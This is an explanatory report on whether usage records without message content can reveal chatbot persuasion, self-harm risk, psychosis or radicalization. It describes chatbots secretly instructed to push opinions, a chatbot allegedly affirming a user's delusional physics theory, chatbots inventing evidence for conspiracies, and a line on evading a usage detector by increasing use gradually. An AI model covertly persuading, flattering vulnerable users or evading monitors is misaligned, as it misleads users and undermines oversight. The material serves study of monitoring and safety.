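Much of the covert group received no argument, but that explains only part of why the covert effect was smaller than the overt one. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one argument because of the secret instruction, which is twice the average for the whole covert group but less than a fifth of the overt effect.

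They also checked whether participants whose conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income changed their minds more. To predict those chances, they replayed each participant's earlier conversations with the secret instruction switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have raised the subject. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group was no more persuaded. However, fewer than two brief remarks in eight weeks is little exposure, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of twenty.

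The timing also favoured the overt conversation, because participants in that group answered the questions straight afterwards, while many in the covert group had last heard an argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this analysis was post hoc and these people may differ from the rest. The overt effect would have faded too. If it had faded as quickly as the GPT-4o effect in the 2025 experiments, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would have remained after a month, roughly four times the overall covert effect. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey to measure how much the effect faded, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

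An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main problem, since covert persuasion had a noticeable effect when people actually discussed the subject. During the warm-up weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, and instructed it to give the others a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the later effect on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after about nine.

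### What a clock would have recorded

A guardian ranking participants by their total time on the platform would have ranked the overt and control groups about equally, although support for the monthly payment had just moved by 21 percentage points in the overt group. Both groups had used the same ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and the overt group's one persuasive conversation would have added a few minutes to each participant's total.

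Message counts would not have identified the covert group either. Over the eight weeks, its members sent an average of about four fewer messages each than the other participants, a difference well within the margin of error. That margin suggests that individual users differed from one another by something like 150 messages. This evidence is limited because the weekly payment for ten conversations probably made usage more similar across participants, and because the covert persuasion changed few minds, leaving little for a signal to detect.

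Outside experiments too, the person who spends more hours with a chatbot will often be the one it persuades less. If the guardian went by total hours, it would watch a programmer who uses a chatbot thirty hours a week and never mentions politics, rather than someone who asks it about a ballot measure for ten minutes and changes their vote.

Time still has some influence, since a person who talks to a chatbot more gives it more opportunities to persuade. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who had used the platform most during the warm-up, but most of the differences between such subgroups could easily have been chance. None of these experiments varied the length of a conversation while keeping everything else the same. In the 2025 experiments, participants decided when to stop, and people who find an argument interesting presumably stay longer. Even if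 longer chats had coincided with larger changes of opinion, the extra time might not have caused them.

How the persuader uses the time seems to matter more than the amount of time. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. An AI model that had to write as slowly and briefly as a human lost its advantage over the best debaters, even though people stayed for just as many exchanges. In the 2025 experiments, the number of claims depended heavily on the instructions. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than ten otherwise. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

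A guardian cannot count claims without reading them, but it could count the words in each reply, a content-blind measure that might be a better signal than hours. The AI models in the 2026 experiments wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. However, chatbots also write long replies about recipes and tax forms, so a high word count would mostly pick out people who ask for detailed help.

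The guardian therefore needs to know whether someone has had a sustained conversation about the subject on which their opinion might change. It can't learn this from content-blind signals, because they don't include the topic.

### What users noticed

Users in the covert group noticed the persuasion a little. They were more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but trusted it just as much.

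Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying to influence its users in secret would risk driving them away, and that pushing harder would make the attempt easier to detect. The first conclusion is based on what participants said they would do. They did not use the chatbot detectably less during the eight weeks, but they were being paid to use it, so the experiment cannot show whether they would otherwise have left.

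The difference is too small to help a guardian identify individual users. If the ratings in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, the total variation distance between them would be about 0.05, so a rule based on the feeling of being persuaded could flag at most five percentage points more of the covert group than of the control group. For the overt conversation, the distance would be about 0.56. People can tell when a chatbot is openly arguing with them, but the argument still persuades them.

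### How well the experiments match ordinary use

The short experiments probably overstate how much chatbots change opinions in daily life. The researchers chose the subject, paid people to discuss it and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that people in real campaigns encounter many competing messages and can ignore them. However, the participants talked only once, with a chatbot they did not know. A familiar assistant that remembers its user might have a larger effect.

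The eight-week experiment comes closer to ordinary use, but its design should have made persuasion easier. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into conversations about work and money. They also paid people to talk more and added economic topics to the home page. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election, and the gap between the Massachusetts ballot measure and the presidential race is consistent with that.

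But the instruction was also very restrained. A company could let its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue at greater length. It could also train the model to persuade, which increased persuasiveness by up to 51% in the 2025 experiments. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary. They had also used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began.

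Neither design covers a user who returns to the same subject with the same persuader week after week. Anna's acquaintance brought up her sister every week for six weeks, and Anna was willing to talk about her. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income once in about thirty conversations and then dropped it. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues leaves open whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. If they do, time spent on one subject might predict a change of opinion quite well, but total time would do so only for people who talk about little else.

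### How rarely people raise elections

Most chatbot use has nothing to do with voting. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. The broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%. On the researchers' own platform, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

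At a rate of 0.51%, a typical user who has ten conversations a week would discuss an election about once in 20 weeks. In practice, some people discuss elections often and many never do. A record of total use would consist almost entirely of conversations that could not have affected anyone's vote.

Interest in politics rises when an election is near. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations in April and May 2026, roughly as much as home furnishing. The share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Most users wanted an explanation or a summary, which is not necessarily safer than advice, because a steady supply of facts persuaded people best in the experiments.

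Velez and colleagues also point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be those who follow it most closely, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change. Obscure ballot measures may be an exception, because even a keen voter may know nothing about them and ask a chatbot for that reason.

### Why a small shift can still decide an election

Political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai, but campaigns still care about it because some elections are that close. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a covert effect of similar size could matter for the same reason.

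In a hypothetical election with a million voters, candidate A would beat candidate B by 502,000 votes to 498,000. But 400,000 of the voters use the same chatbot, and its operator has secretly told it to favour B. If the chatbot wins over a net 1% of those users, 4,000 people switch from A to B, and B wins by 502,000 to 498,000. The 1% is only an illustration. The eight-week experiment estimated an effect of one percentage point, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect, and a presidential race would probably be harder to influence than opinions on basic income.

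Sustained conversations have a much larger effect on each person but reach fewer people, so they may not change an election result that a weak influence on everyone could. Suppose instead that the chatbot argues openly for B and that 5% of its users, or 20,000 people, discuss the election with it at length. If it increases B's share among them by two points, as Harris's chatbot did for her, 400 people switch and A still wins. If the increase is seven points, close to the effect of Poilievre's chatbot in Canada, 1,400 people switch and A wins by 1,200 votes.

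The weak influence is also harder to trace to individuals. In the first scenario, 99% of the chatbot's users vote as they would have anyway, and the other 1% need not have used it for longer or at different hours. A guardian that suspected all 400,000 users of having been persuaded would be wrong about 396,000 of them. The change would show only in the totals, where repeated surveys of many voters might detect it.

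## Can usage patterns reveal self-harm ideation or a break with reality?

Despair and mania often disrupt sleep and work, while a changed vote need not, so they seem more likely to leave traces in a record of when and how much a person uses a phone or a chatbot. The traces researchers have found so far are faint. Total hours of use barely help identify who is having suicidal thoughts, and late-night use helps only slightly more.

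Sudden changes in a person's usage habits look more promising for detecting delusions. In one court case, an alarm based only on message counts could have gone off eight days before the man first went to an emergency room. But one case can't show how often the same alarm would go off for people who are well.

### Late nights and typing

*Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* (Jacobucci, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 79 adults in and around South Bend, Indiana, who had all recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. For 28 days, an app took a screenshot every five seconds while their phones were in use, producing 7.5 million images. Participants also received six prompts a day on their phones about suicidal thoughts at that moment, and answered about 69% of them.

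The screenshots captured everything on the screen, but this analysis used almost none of that content. The researchers counted screenshots to measure how long each phone was in use at each hour. Software also checked for a visible keyboard, as a sign that the person was typing and not just scrolling or watching.

Total phone use was a poor guide to suicidal thoughts. One analysis found no link between phone use on one day and suicidal thoughts on the next. Another found a small link when it compared each person's use with their own average. Heavier users did not consistently report more suicidal thoughts than lighter users, and in one analysis they reported fewer.

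The time of day and the kind of use mattered somewhat more. Participants reported passive suicidal thoughts, such as feeling that life is not worth living, in 37% of the surveys. The table converts the researchers' estimates into rough probabilities, showing how that 37% would change if someone exceeded their own usual level by one standard deviation.

| What the person does more than usual | Chance of reporting passive suicidal thoughts the next day |
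|---|---|
| Uses the phone between 11 pm and 1 am | 40% |
| Uses the phone during the previous day | 39% |
| Types between 1 am and 5 am | 35% |
| Types during the previous day | 32% |

Both typing figures are for a fixed amount of total phone use. They complicate the task of a guardian that monitors chatbot use, because a person who confides in a chatbot at two in the morning is typing, and typing at that hour was associated with slightly fewer suicidal thoughts. The researchers suggest that active use may distract people or connect them with others. They could not tell whom participants were writing to, and because the recordings ended in January 2024, few of the messages probably went to chatbots.

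People reported more suicidal thoughts after nights when their longest break from the phone lasted four to seven hours than after nights when it lasted seven to nine. But a longest break of under four hours, which should mean even less sleep, made no detectable difference.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study of patterns of nighttime smartphone use*, Nick Ballou of the Oxford Internet Institute praised the detailed logs but pointed out that the researchers had not registered their analyses in advance. Readers therefore can't know how many other analyses they tried, and several results were barely significant. Ballou also wanted them to test the reverse explanation, that suicidal thoughts keep people on their phones. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, called most of the effects small enough to be noise and noted that the researchers had not accounted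 for stress or bullying. Ferguson and another critic, Ben Carter, mistakenly treated phone use as self-reported, when the app had recorded it.

For a guardian who treats late-night use as a warning sign, it matters little whether the use causes suicidal thoughts or results from them. It matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to prevent the thoughts by taking the phone away. In either case the effects are small, and even if they are real, a 40% chance instead of 37% hardly helps anyone decide whom to contact.

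Everyone in the sample was already at risk, so the results also don't provide a false-positive rate for the general public. To measure that rate, researchers would have to record the same data from people without suicidal thoughts, many of whom are also awake and using their phones at midnight.

### How well the clock predicts the next answer

A real link between two measurements can still be useless for prediction. Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested prediction directly in *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models*, using recordings from 70 of the same participants. They trained one model only on content-blind information: the hour, the day of the week and the number of screenshots in the two hours before a survey. They trained others on the screenshots themselves, so these models could use what the person had read, watched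 and typed.

They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen survey that indicated active suicidal thoughts above a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| What the model used | Later surveys from people it had trained on | People it had never seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hour, weekday and amount of use | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| The screenshots (best model) | 0.83 | About 0.50 |

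The content-blind model was barely better than guessing. It did not use typing, the previous night or the person's own average, so a richer model might do better. But the small effects in the 2025 analysis give little reason to expect a large improvement.

Using screen content improved predictions only for people whose data the model had been trained on, and much of the 0.83 score came from learning which participants often had suicidal thoughts. Replacing every prediction with the average for that person raised the score to 0.86. The model's median score for distinguishing worse moments from better ones within a single person was 0.70, and the researchers could calculate this for only 39 people.

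For people whose data it had not been trained on, the best image model predicted no better than timing alone. A cruder method, which searched the screen text for 276 crisis-related terms, scored 0.62. Jacobucci and colleagues suspect that signs of risk differ greatly between people, so using a particular app could signal risk for one person but not for another. But the models may have had too few examples, since they learned from only about 35 people. A guardian therefore has little basis for judging a new user's risk, even if it can read the text on the screen.

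### Hours of use among young people

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) followed 4,285 American children from the age of about ten. Total screen time at the start was not linked to suicidal thoughts or behaviour four years later, but compulsive use was. Compared with children who had low scores for compulsive social media use, those whose scores rose over the years had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour, and those with the highest scores had 2.39 times the risk. Another large study of children seems to disagree about total screen time.

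Rasmussen, Strandberg-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Associations of screen time and physical activity with suicidality in adolescents*, did find a link between hours of screen time and suicidality. They asked 28,613 Danish children at age 11 how long they spent at a computer or watching television, and at 18 whether they had ever had suicidal thoughts. For girls who had reported at least six hours a day, the odds of having had suicidal thoughts rather than none were 1.67 times those for girls who had reported under two hours. The odds rose with the number of hours. Among boys, screen time was significantly linked with suicide attempts but not with suicidal thoughts.

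Both findings may be right. The Danish sample was almost seven times as large, which makes weak links easier to detect, and it covered suicidal thoughts up to age 18. The children also described their habits between 2010 and 2014, when screen time was not usually spent talking to an AI system.

Physical activity was a better content-blind measure than hours of screen time in the Danish data. Girls who were the least active at 11 had 2.18 times the risk of suicidal thoughts of the most active girls, and for boys the ratio was 2.11. A step counter might therefore be at least as informative as a screen-time log.

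#### From a doubled risk to a useful flag

To be right half the time, a flag for suicidal planning has to be about 670 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one. The youth studies report a different kind of ratio, which compares the risk in a high-use group with the risk in a low-use group. Even a doubled risk therefore doesn't show how well a flag would work, which depends on how many affected and unaffected people it would pick out.

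In *Objectively Measured Smartphone Use and Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among College Students*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected the phones' own usage records from 16,668 students at six Chinese universities who had not been selected for being at risk. Of these, 627 had injured themselves in the past month without intending to die. The odds of self-injury were 1.63 times as high among students who used their phones for at least 63 hours a week as among those who used them for under 21 hours. On these figures, a rule that flagged everyone with at least 63 hours of use would have picked out 279 of the 627 students, but also 5,542 of the 16,041 who had not injured themselves.

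The table gives comparable figures for all three groups. The American figures are a rough calculation from the published risk ratios, the share of children in each group and an overall rate of about 5% for suicidal behaviour, as reported in NewYork-Presbyterian's *JAMA Study Links Addictive Screen Use to Suicidal Behavior in Adolescents*.

| Flag | Harm | Affected people flagged | Others flagged | How many times likelier a flag is in affected people |
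|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 or more hours of phone use a week, Chinese students | Self-injury in the past month | 44% | 35% | 1.3 |
| 4 or more hours of screen time a day at age 11, Danish girls | Suicidal thoughts by age 18 | 27% | 21% | 1.3 |
| High or rising compulsive use of social media, American children | Suicidal behaviour four years on | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |

If flags this weak worked equally well for suicidal planning, only about one flag in 500 would be correct at OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%. More careful data collection would make little difference, because Wang and colleagues' records came from the phones, so poor memory can't explain the result. The total variation distance across their four bands of weekly use is 0.10, the same as in the earlier invented example.

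Compulsive use is the best of the three flags, but it would cover many children. Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025) reports that nearly half of the American children studied had high compulsive phone use throughout the study, and that it increased in another 25%. A guardian that flagged both groups would flag almost three quarters of the children. HealthDay's *Addictive Screen Use Tied to Suicidal Behaviors in Early Adolescence* quotes the researchers' warning that targeting total screen time "may unnecessarily involve low-risk youths", and the same seems true of targeting compulsive phone use.

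A guardian also can't tell from screen time alone whether a child's phone use is compulsive. Xiao and colleagues measured compulsion with questionnaires about how often children felt driven to use a device, how hard they found it to stop and how upset they were without it. Two children may each spend three hours on their phones, but only one may panic when putting the phone down. Software could measure a proxy, such as how quickly a child returns after a time limit closes an app, but Xiao and colleagues did not test one.

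### Comparing people with their own past

Most of these measures compare people with one another. A guardian could instead look for changes in each user's own habits. Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, sued OpenAI, and his lawsuit includes enough numbers to show how this might work.

According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Irwin sent ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day in the winter of 2024–25, all about work. In the spring, he began to discuss physics and his feelings, and his messages rose to about 50 a day. He came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT allegedly praised the theory and told him it had survived rigorous testing. He sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May 2025, and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. On 26 May his mother took him to an emergency room. He spent 63 days in hospital between May and August, and a psychiatrist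 diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, probably driven by his conversations with AI. He had no history of psychiatric problems.

Engineers have a standard tool for noticing that a machine has drifted from its normal setting, called the cumulative sum. It keeps a running score, S, which the guardian would update once a day:

S = max(0, previous S + today's count − usual count − allowance)

The usual count is the person's normal number of messages a day, and the allowance is the number of extra messages the guardian ignores. When a day's messages exceed the sum of the usual count and the allowance, S rises by the excess. On a quieter day S falls, but never below zero, so a month of light use does not cancel out a later surge. The guardian raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

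Irwin's usual count was about 15 messages a day. The detector's allowance is 40, so it ignores any day with up to 55 messages. Its threshold is 150. The complaint gives only two-day totals for May, so the table splits each total evenly between the two days. The 50 messages shown for 20 May are an assumption, because there is no figure for that day.

| Date | Messages that day | Change in S | S at the end of the day |
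|---|---|---|---|
| December to March | 10 to 20 | None | 0 |
| April to mid-May | About 50 | None | 0 |
| 18 May | 234 | +179 | 179 (alarm) |
| 19 May | 233 | +178 | 357 |
| 20 May | 50 | −5 | 352 |
| 21 May | 730 | +675 | 1,027 |
| 22 May | 730 | +675 | 1,702 |

The alarm comes on 18 May, eight days before the emergency visit. If Irwin sent most of the 467 messages from those two days on the second day, the alarm comes on 19 May instead.

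Eight days might have been enough to help. Irwin's mother had heard about the theory by 18 May, and on 24 May the family noticed him pacing and talking to himself at his birthday party. According to the complaint, they could not make sense of his behaviour because they did not know what was happening between him and ChatGPT. A notice that he was sending fifteen times his usual number of messages, without any of their content, might have helped them connect his behaviour to his ChatGPT use. It is less certain that he would have listened to them, since ChatGPT had allegedly told him that his mother could not understand his work.

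#### What depends on the settings

A simpler rule, such as an alarm at 200 messages in a day, would also have caught a surge this large. The cumulative sum is more useful for small, persistent changes. With an allowance of 10 instead of 40, each day of 50 messages would have added 25 to the score, and the alarm would have come on the sixth such day. That could have been weeks before the surge, when Irwin might have been easier to reach. But a person who starts writing a novel or planning a wedding with a chatbot may also go from 15 messages a day to 50 and stay there.

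How often the guardian recalculates its baseline also matters. If it never does, someone who changes jobs may set off alarms indefinitely. If it does so every few weeks, the problematic use becomes part of the baseline. By mid-May, the baseline for Irwin might have reached 50 messages a day. S would then have been 144 on 18 May, just short of the threshold, and the alarm would have come a day later. That delay hardly matters here, but use that rose slowly enough would never set off an alarm. A persuader with information about the detector could therefore evade it by increasing use gradually.

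A guardian could count hours without sleep instead of messages. The complaint states that Irwin had not slept in days, and his 1,460 messages average one every two minutes around the clock. Someone who messages a chatbot at every hour of the night for two nights is almost certainly awake, whatever the conversation is about. However, nights without a long break from the phone are common in some groups. In the Indiana recordings, about 14% of the survey answers followed a night on which the phone was never idle for four hours straight.

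#### The harmless surges that never reach a court

Irwin's figures are allegations from lawyers who are trying to win a case, and the lawyers chose which days to count. The settings in the example have a similar weakness. They were chosen after the surge was known, which makes it easy to design an alarm that goes off at the right time.

The more serious gap is that the complaints leave out harmless surges in use, such as a student sending 300 messages the weekend before an exam or a programmer spending two nights tracking down a bug. Suppose a service has a million users, and each has one harmless surge a year that is large enough to set off the detector. The detector would then raise about 19,200 false alarms a week. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 700 of the million. Even if the detector caught all of them,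 only 3.5% of its alarms would be correct.

A much higher threshold could make the alarm more accurate, but it would miss most cases. Suppose the alarm goes off only after two days in a row with more than 700 messages each. If 5% of the 700 people with signs of psychosis or mania write that much, but only one in 50,000 of the other users do, there are 35 true alarms and 20 false ones. Almost two thirds of the alarms would be correct, which is unusually high for a signal that ignores content, but 665 people would be missed. For Irwin, the alarm would have gone off at the end of 22 May, four days before the emergency visit.

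These shares are guesses, but a chatbot company could measure them at little cost. It already has every user's message counts, so it could run the detector on a random sample of past accounts and see how often it goes off. It would then need to find out how those users were doing, for instance by having clinicians review some flagged and some unflagged accounts.

### When the words give a warning before the hours do

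Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose conversations about his brother came up earlier, seems to have changed what he wrote about well before his hours on ChatGPT became striking. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes his parents' allegations. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025, and died by suicide in April. OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, with the rate rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

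The article gives no daily usage figures before March, so we can't tell when a change detector would have raised an alert. Four hours a day is a lot even for a teenager, but some teenagers spend that long on homework or role-play. The flagged messages indicated the actual danger, and they began about three months earlier.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT was to blame. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. If OpenAI is right about his history, a detector that looks for changes in habit also couldn't have detected when those thoughts began, because they were older than its records and its baseline would have come from a time when he was already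 unwell.

#### Long relationships made of short conversations

Another approach is to look for unusually long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to their own or their families' reports, and whose messages showed signs of delusional thinking. An AI model labelled every message for features such as romantic interest, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

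Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a guardian that flagged only long conversations would have missed at least half of the conversations of people known to be in serious trouble. The average was 82 messages because some conversations were very long. Counting all of a person's messages across conversations would work better, since the average participant exchanged more than 20,000 messages with chatbots. But Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, so their data can't show how many people exchange that many messages without coming to harm.

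After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These statements may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to make and receive them. A guardian that measures only length could not distinguish a long romantic conversation from a long one about taxes.

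The same logs show that a signal can be much more precise when it uses the words in the messages. The AI model flagged 81 user messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and two researchers who reviewed them agreed with 69 of the flags (85%), although such messages were extremely rare even in this group. For violent thoughts, 82 of 133 flags were right (62%).

These figures leave out messages the model missed, and Moore and colleagues point out that people may use euphemisms for suicide. Raine's parents allege a serious miss, saying OpenAI's software gave the last image he sent a self-harm risk of 0%. Reading messages can fail badly, but nothing in the phone studies suggests that hours of use or message counts could come close to an 85% success rate.

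### A death that surprised everyone nearby

Sometimes there may be no visible change to detect. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she had used the word depression. But neither they nor her best friend knew how much she was suffering, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, her friend found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages on Rottenberg's laptop, where she had confided in a ChatGPT therapist she called Harry.

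The 1,800 pages in that log average 12 a day over five months. Someone revising a long document with a chatbot could easily produce as much, so volume alone might not have set her apart from other users. A change detector might have flagged her if most of the pages came in a few long nights, but if she wrote a little every evening, there would have been no change to detect. NPR does not report how the pages were spread over time.

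A guardian that compared her usage with her own past would also have had no settled period to use as a baseline. She had left her job earlier in 2024, spent the summer travelling and was looking for work in the autumn. Each of these changes could alter how much a person uses a chatbot, and when.

ChatGPT, which could read what she wrote, did recommend the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. Anyone in the United States can call or text 988 at any time, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention lists hotlines in other countries. Her mother believes that confiding in the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. A guardian with access only to her hours of use could not have detected what she was confiding. Her parents already attributed her sleeplessness to worry about finding a job, and long evenings at a laptop would have fitted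 that explanation.

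## Can radicalization be recognized without reading the messages?

Radicalization may be even harder to detect from usage records than despair, because people can adopt extremist beliefs without losing sleep or missing work. On YouTube, far-right videos did not make up a larger share of long viewing sessions than of short ones. In chatbot experiments, a five-to-ten-minute conversation could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as a similar conversation weakened it.

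A guardian also has to decide whether it is looking for extremist beliefs or for violence, since most people with extremist beliefs never attack anyone. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on the site in an average month between 2016 and 2019. Some were probably curious, and many may have agreed with what they saw. At most a tiny fraction can have planned violence, so even a perfect list of viewers would be almost useless for finding the dangerous ones.

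### What viewing records show

Studies of YouTube can measure exposure well because they record what people watch instead of relying on their memory. Hosseinmardi and colleagues analysed 21 million video views by 309,813 Americans on desktop computers over four years. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans for a median of 133 days, using a browser extension that participants installed in the second half of 2020. Most participants had also answered questions about their attitudes two years earlier.

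Extremist viewing was rare and concentrated among a few people. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 6% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel, such as one run by a white supremacist. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on these channels. That is about seven people, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the larger study also found that only about 0.05% of users got their YouTube news mainly from far-right channels.

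These viewers would hardly stand out by their total time on YouTube. People who subscribed to extremist channels watched them for an average of 15 minutes a week. For channels outside news and fringe politics, the average was 214 minutes. If a subscriber also watched 214 minutes of those other channels, the extremist videos would add only 7% to their viewing time.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at a content-blind measure, session length. Far-right videos did not become more common as a session went on, even in sessions of 20 or more videos, and they made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. Chen and colleagues found no upward trend in longer sessions either. Far-right videos should have become more common if YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to more extreme videos, as critics had claimed. A guardian that flagged long sessions would mostly have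 found people watching something other than news.

The median member of the far-right group spent up to nearly twice as long watching each month as the median member of a mainstream group. But the mainstream left-leaning group was about 13 times as large as the far-right group, so a rule based on heavy viewing would probably still flag mostly people outside the far-right group.

Neither study tests a fully content-blind guardian, because both relied on experts who had classified channels by their content. Once channels are classified, the extremist audience is fairly easy to recognize. About 85% of extremist video views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Chatbots have no channels to classify, since a user can discuss both everyday topics and extremist ideas with the same assistant.

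### Does exposure come before belief?

Tracking viewing time can give an early warning only if people spend time with extremist material before they come to believe it. Chen and colleagues found signs of the opposite order. Their participants had rated statements measuring hostile sexism in 2018, such as that women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination, and these ratings predicted what they watched in 2020. The researchers' model predicts about five seconds of extremist videos a week for someone with the lowest possible score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest. Racial resentment also predicted viewing on its own, but not after accounting for sexism. Feelings towards Jews did not predict viewing.

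However, nobody recorded what these people had watched before 2018, and earlier videos may have helped form their resentment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most susceptible users may have been radicalized before YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019.

Some older evidence suggests that exposure leads people to more extreme content. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) traced users through more than 72 million comments and found that they consistently moved from milder channels to more extreme ones. Many commenters on white nationalist "alt-right" channels had earlier commented on milder ones. But this doesn't show how many viewers of the milder channels end up at the extreme ones, and commenters may be unusually committed. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' data, about 2% of those who mainly watched "anti-woke" channels in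 one month had joined the far-right group by the next, while 6% of the far-right group had moved the other way.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compared people who had watched four far-right videos in one session with similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. Afterwards, the first group's daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds more than the second group's. The videos might have caused this, or the first group may have been more interested to begin with.

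If belief comes before exposure, a signal based on exposure time identifies people who are already convinced. The signal might arrive in time if exposure comes first, but the guardian would still have to know what people were watching.

### The same conversation in opposite directions

Chatbot experiments allow a more direct test, because researchers can reverse a conversation's argument while keeping its format the same. The first large experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested only the helpful direction. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. After three exchanges, which took an average of 8.4 minutes, their belief had fallen by about 20%, and it was still lower two months later.

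*Science* attached an expression of concern to this paper in 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset and in how they screened participants. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 people, in which the effect is still about 20%.

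Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested both directions on 3,996 Americans.

1. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part.
2. A random draw decided whether the chatbot would argue for the theory or against it. Apart from the direction, its instructions were the same, and in three of the four experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.
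3. Participants could leave after their second message, and the conversation ended after their tenth. On average they sent four or five.
4. They rated their belief again. A second chatbot then corrected the false claims for everyone who had heard the case for the theory.

| Experiment | Length of conversation | Change in belief when the chatbot argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
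|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, with believers | 8.4 minutes (mean) | Not tested | −12 to −17 points |
| 2026: GPT-4o without safeguards | 5.2 minutes (median) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2026: standard GPT-4o | 5.7 minutes (median) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 2026: GPT-4o with an instruction to argue truthfully | 5.3 minutes (median) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 2026: average of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 | 9.6 minutes (median, including GPT-5.2) | +20.1 | −20.3 |

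The 2024 range comes from the original analysis and compares believers with a control group.

The 2026 paper reports a single median length for harmful and helpful conversations combined, so one kind may have been slightly longer than the other. A large difference is unlikely because both kinds followed the same format. If their lengths have the same distribution, the total variation distance is zero and duration alone cannot distinguish them. The conversations are online, so anyone could measure the difference.

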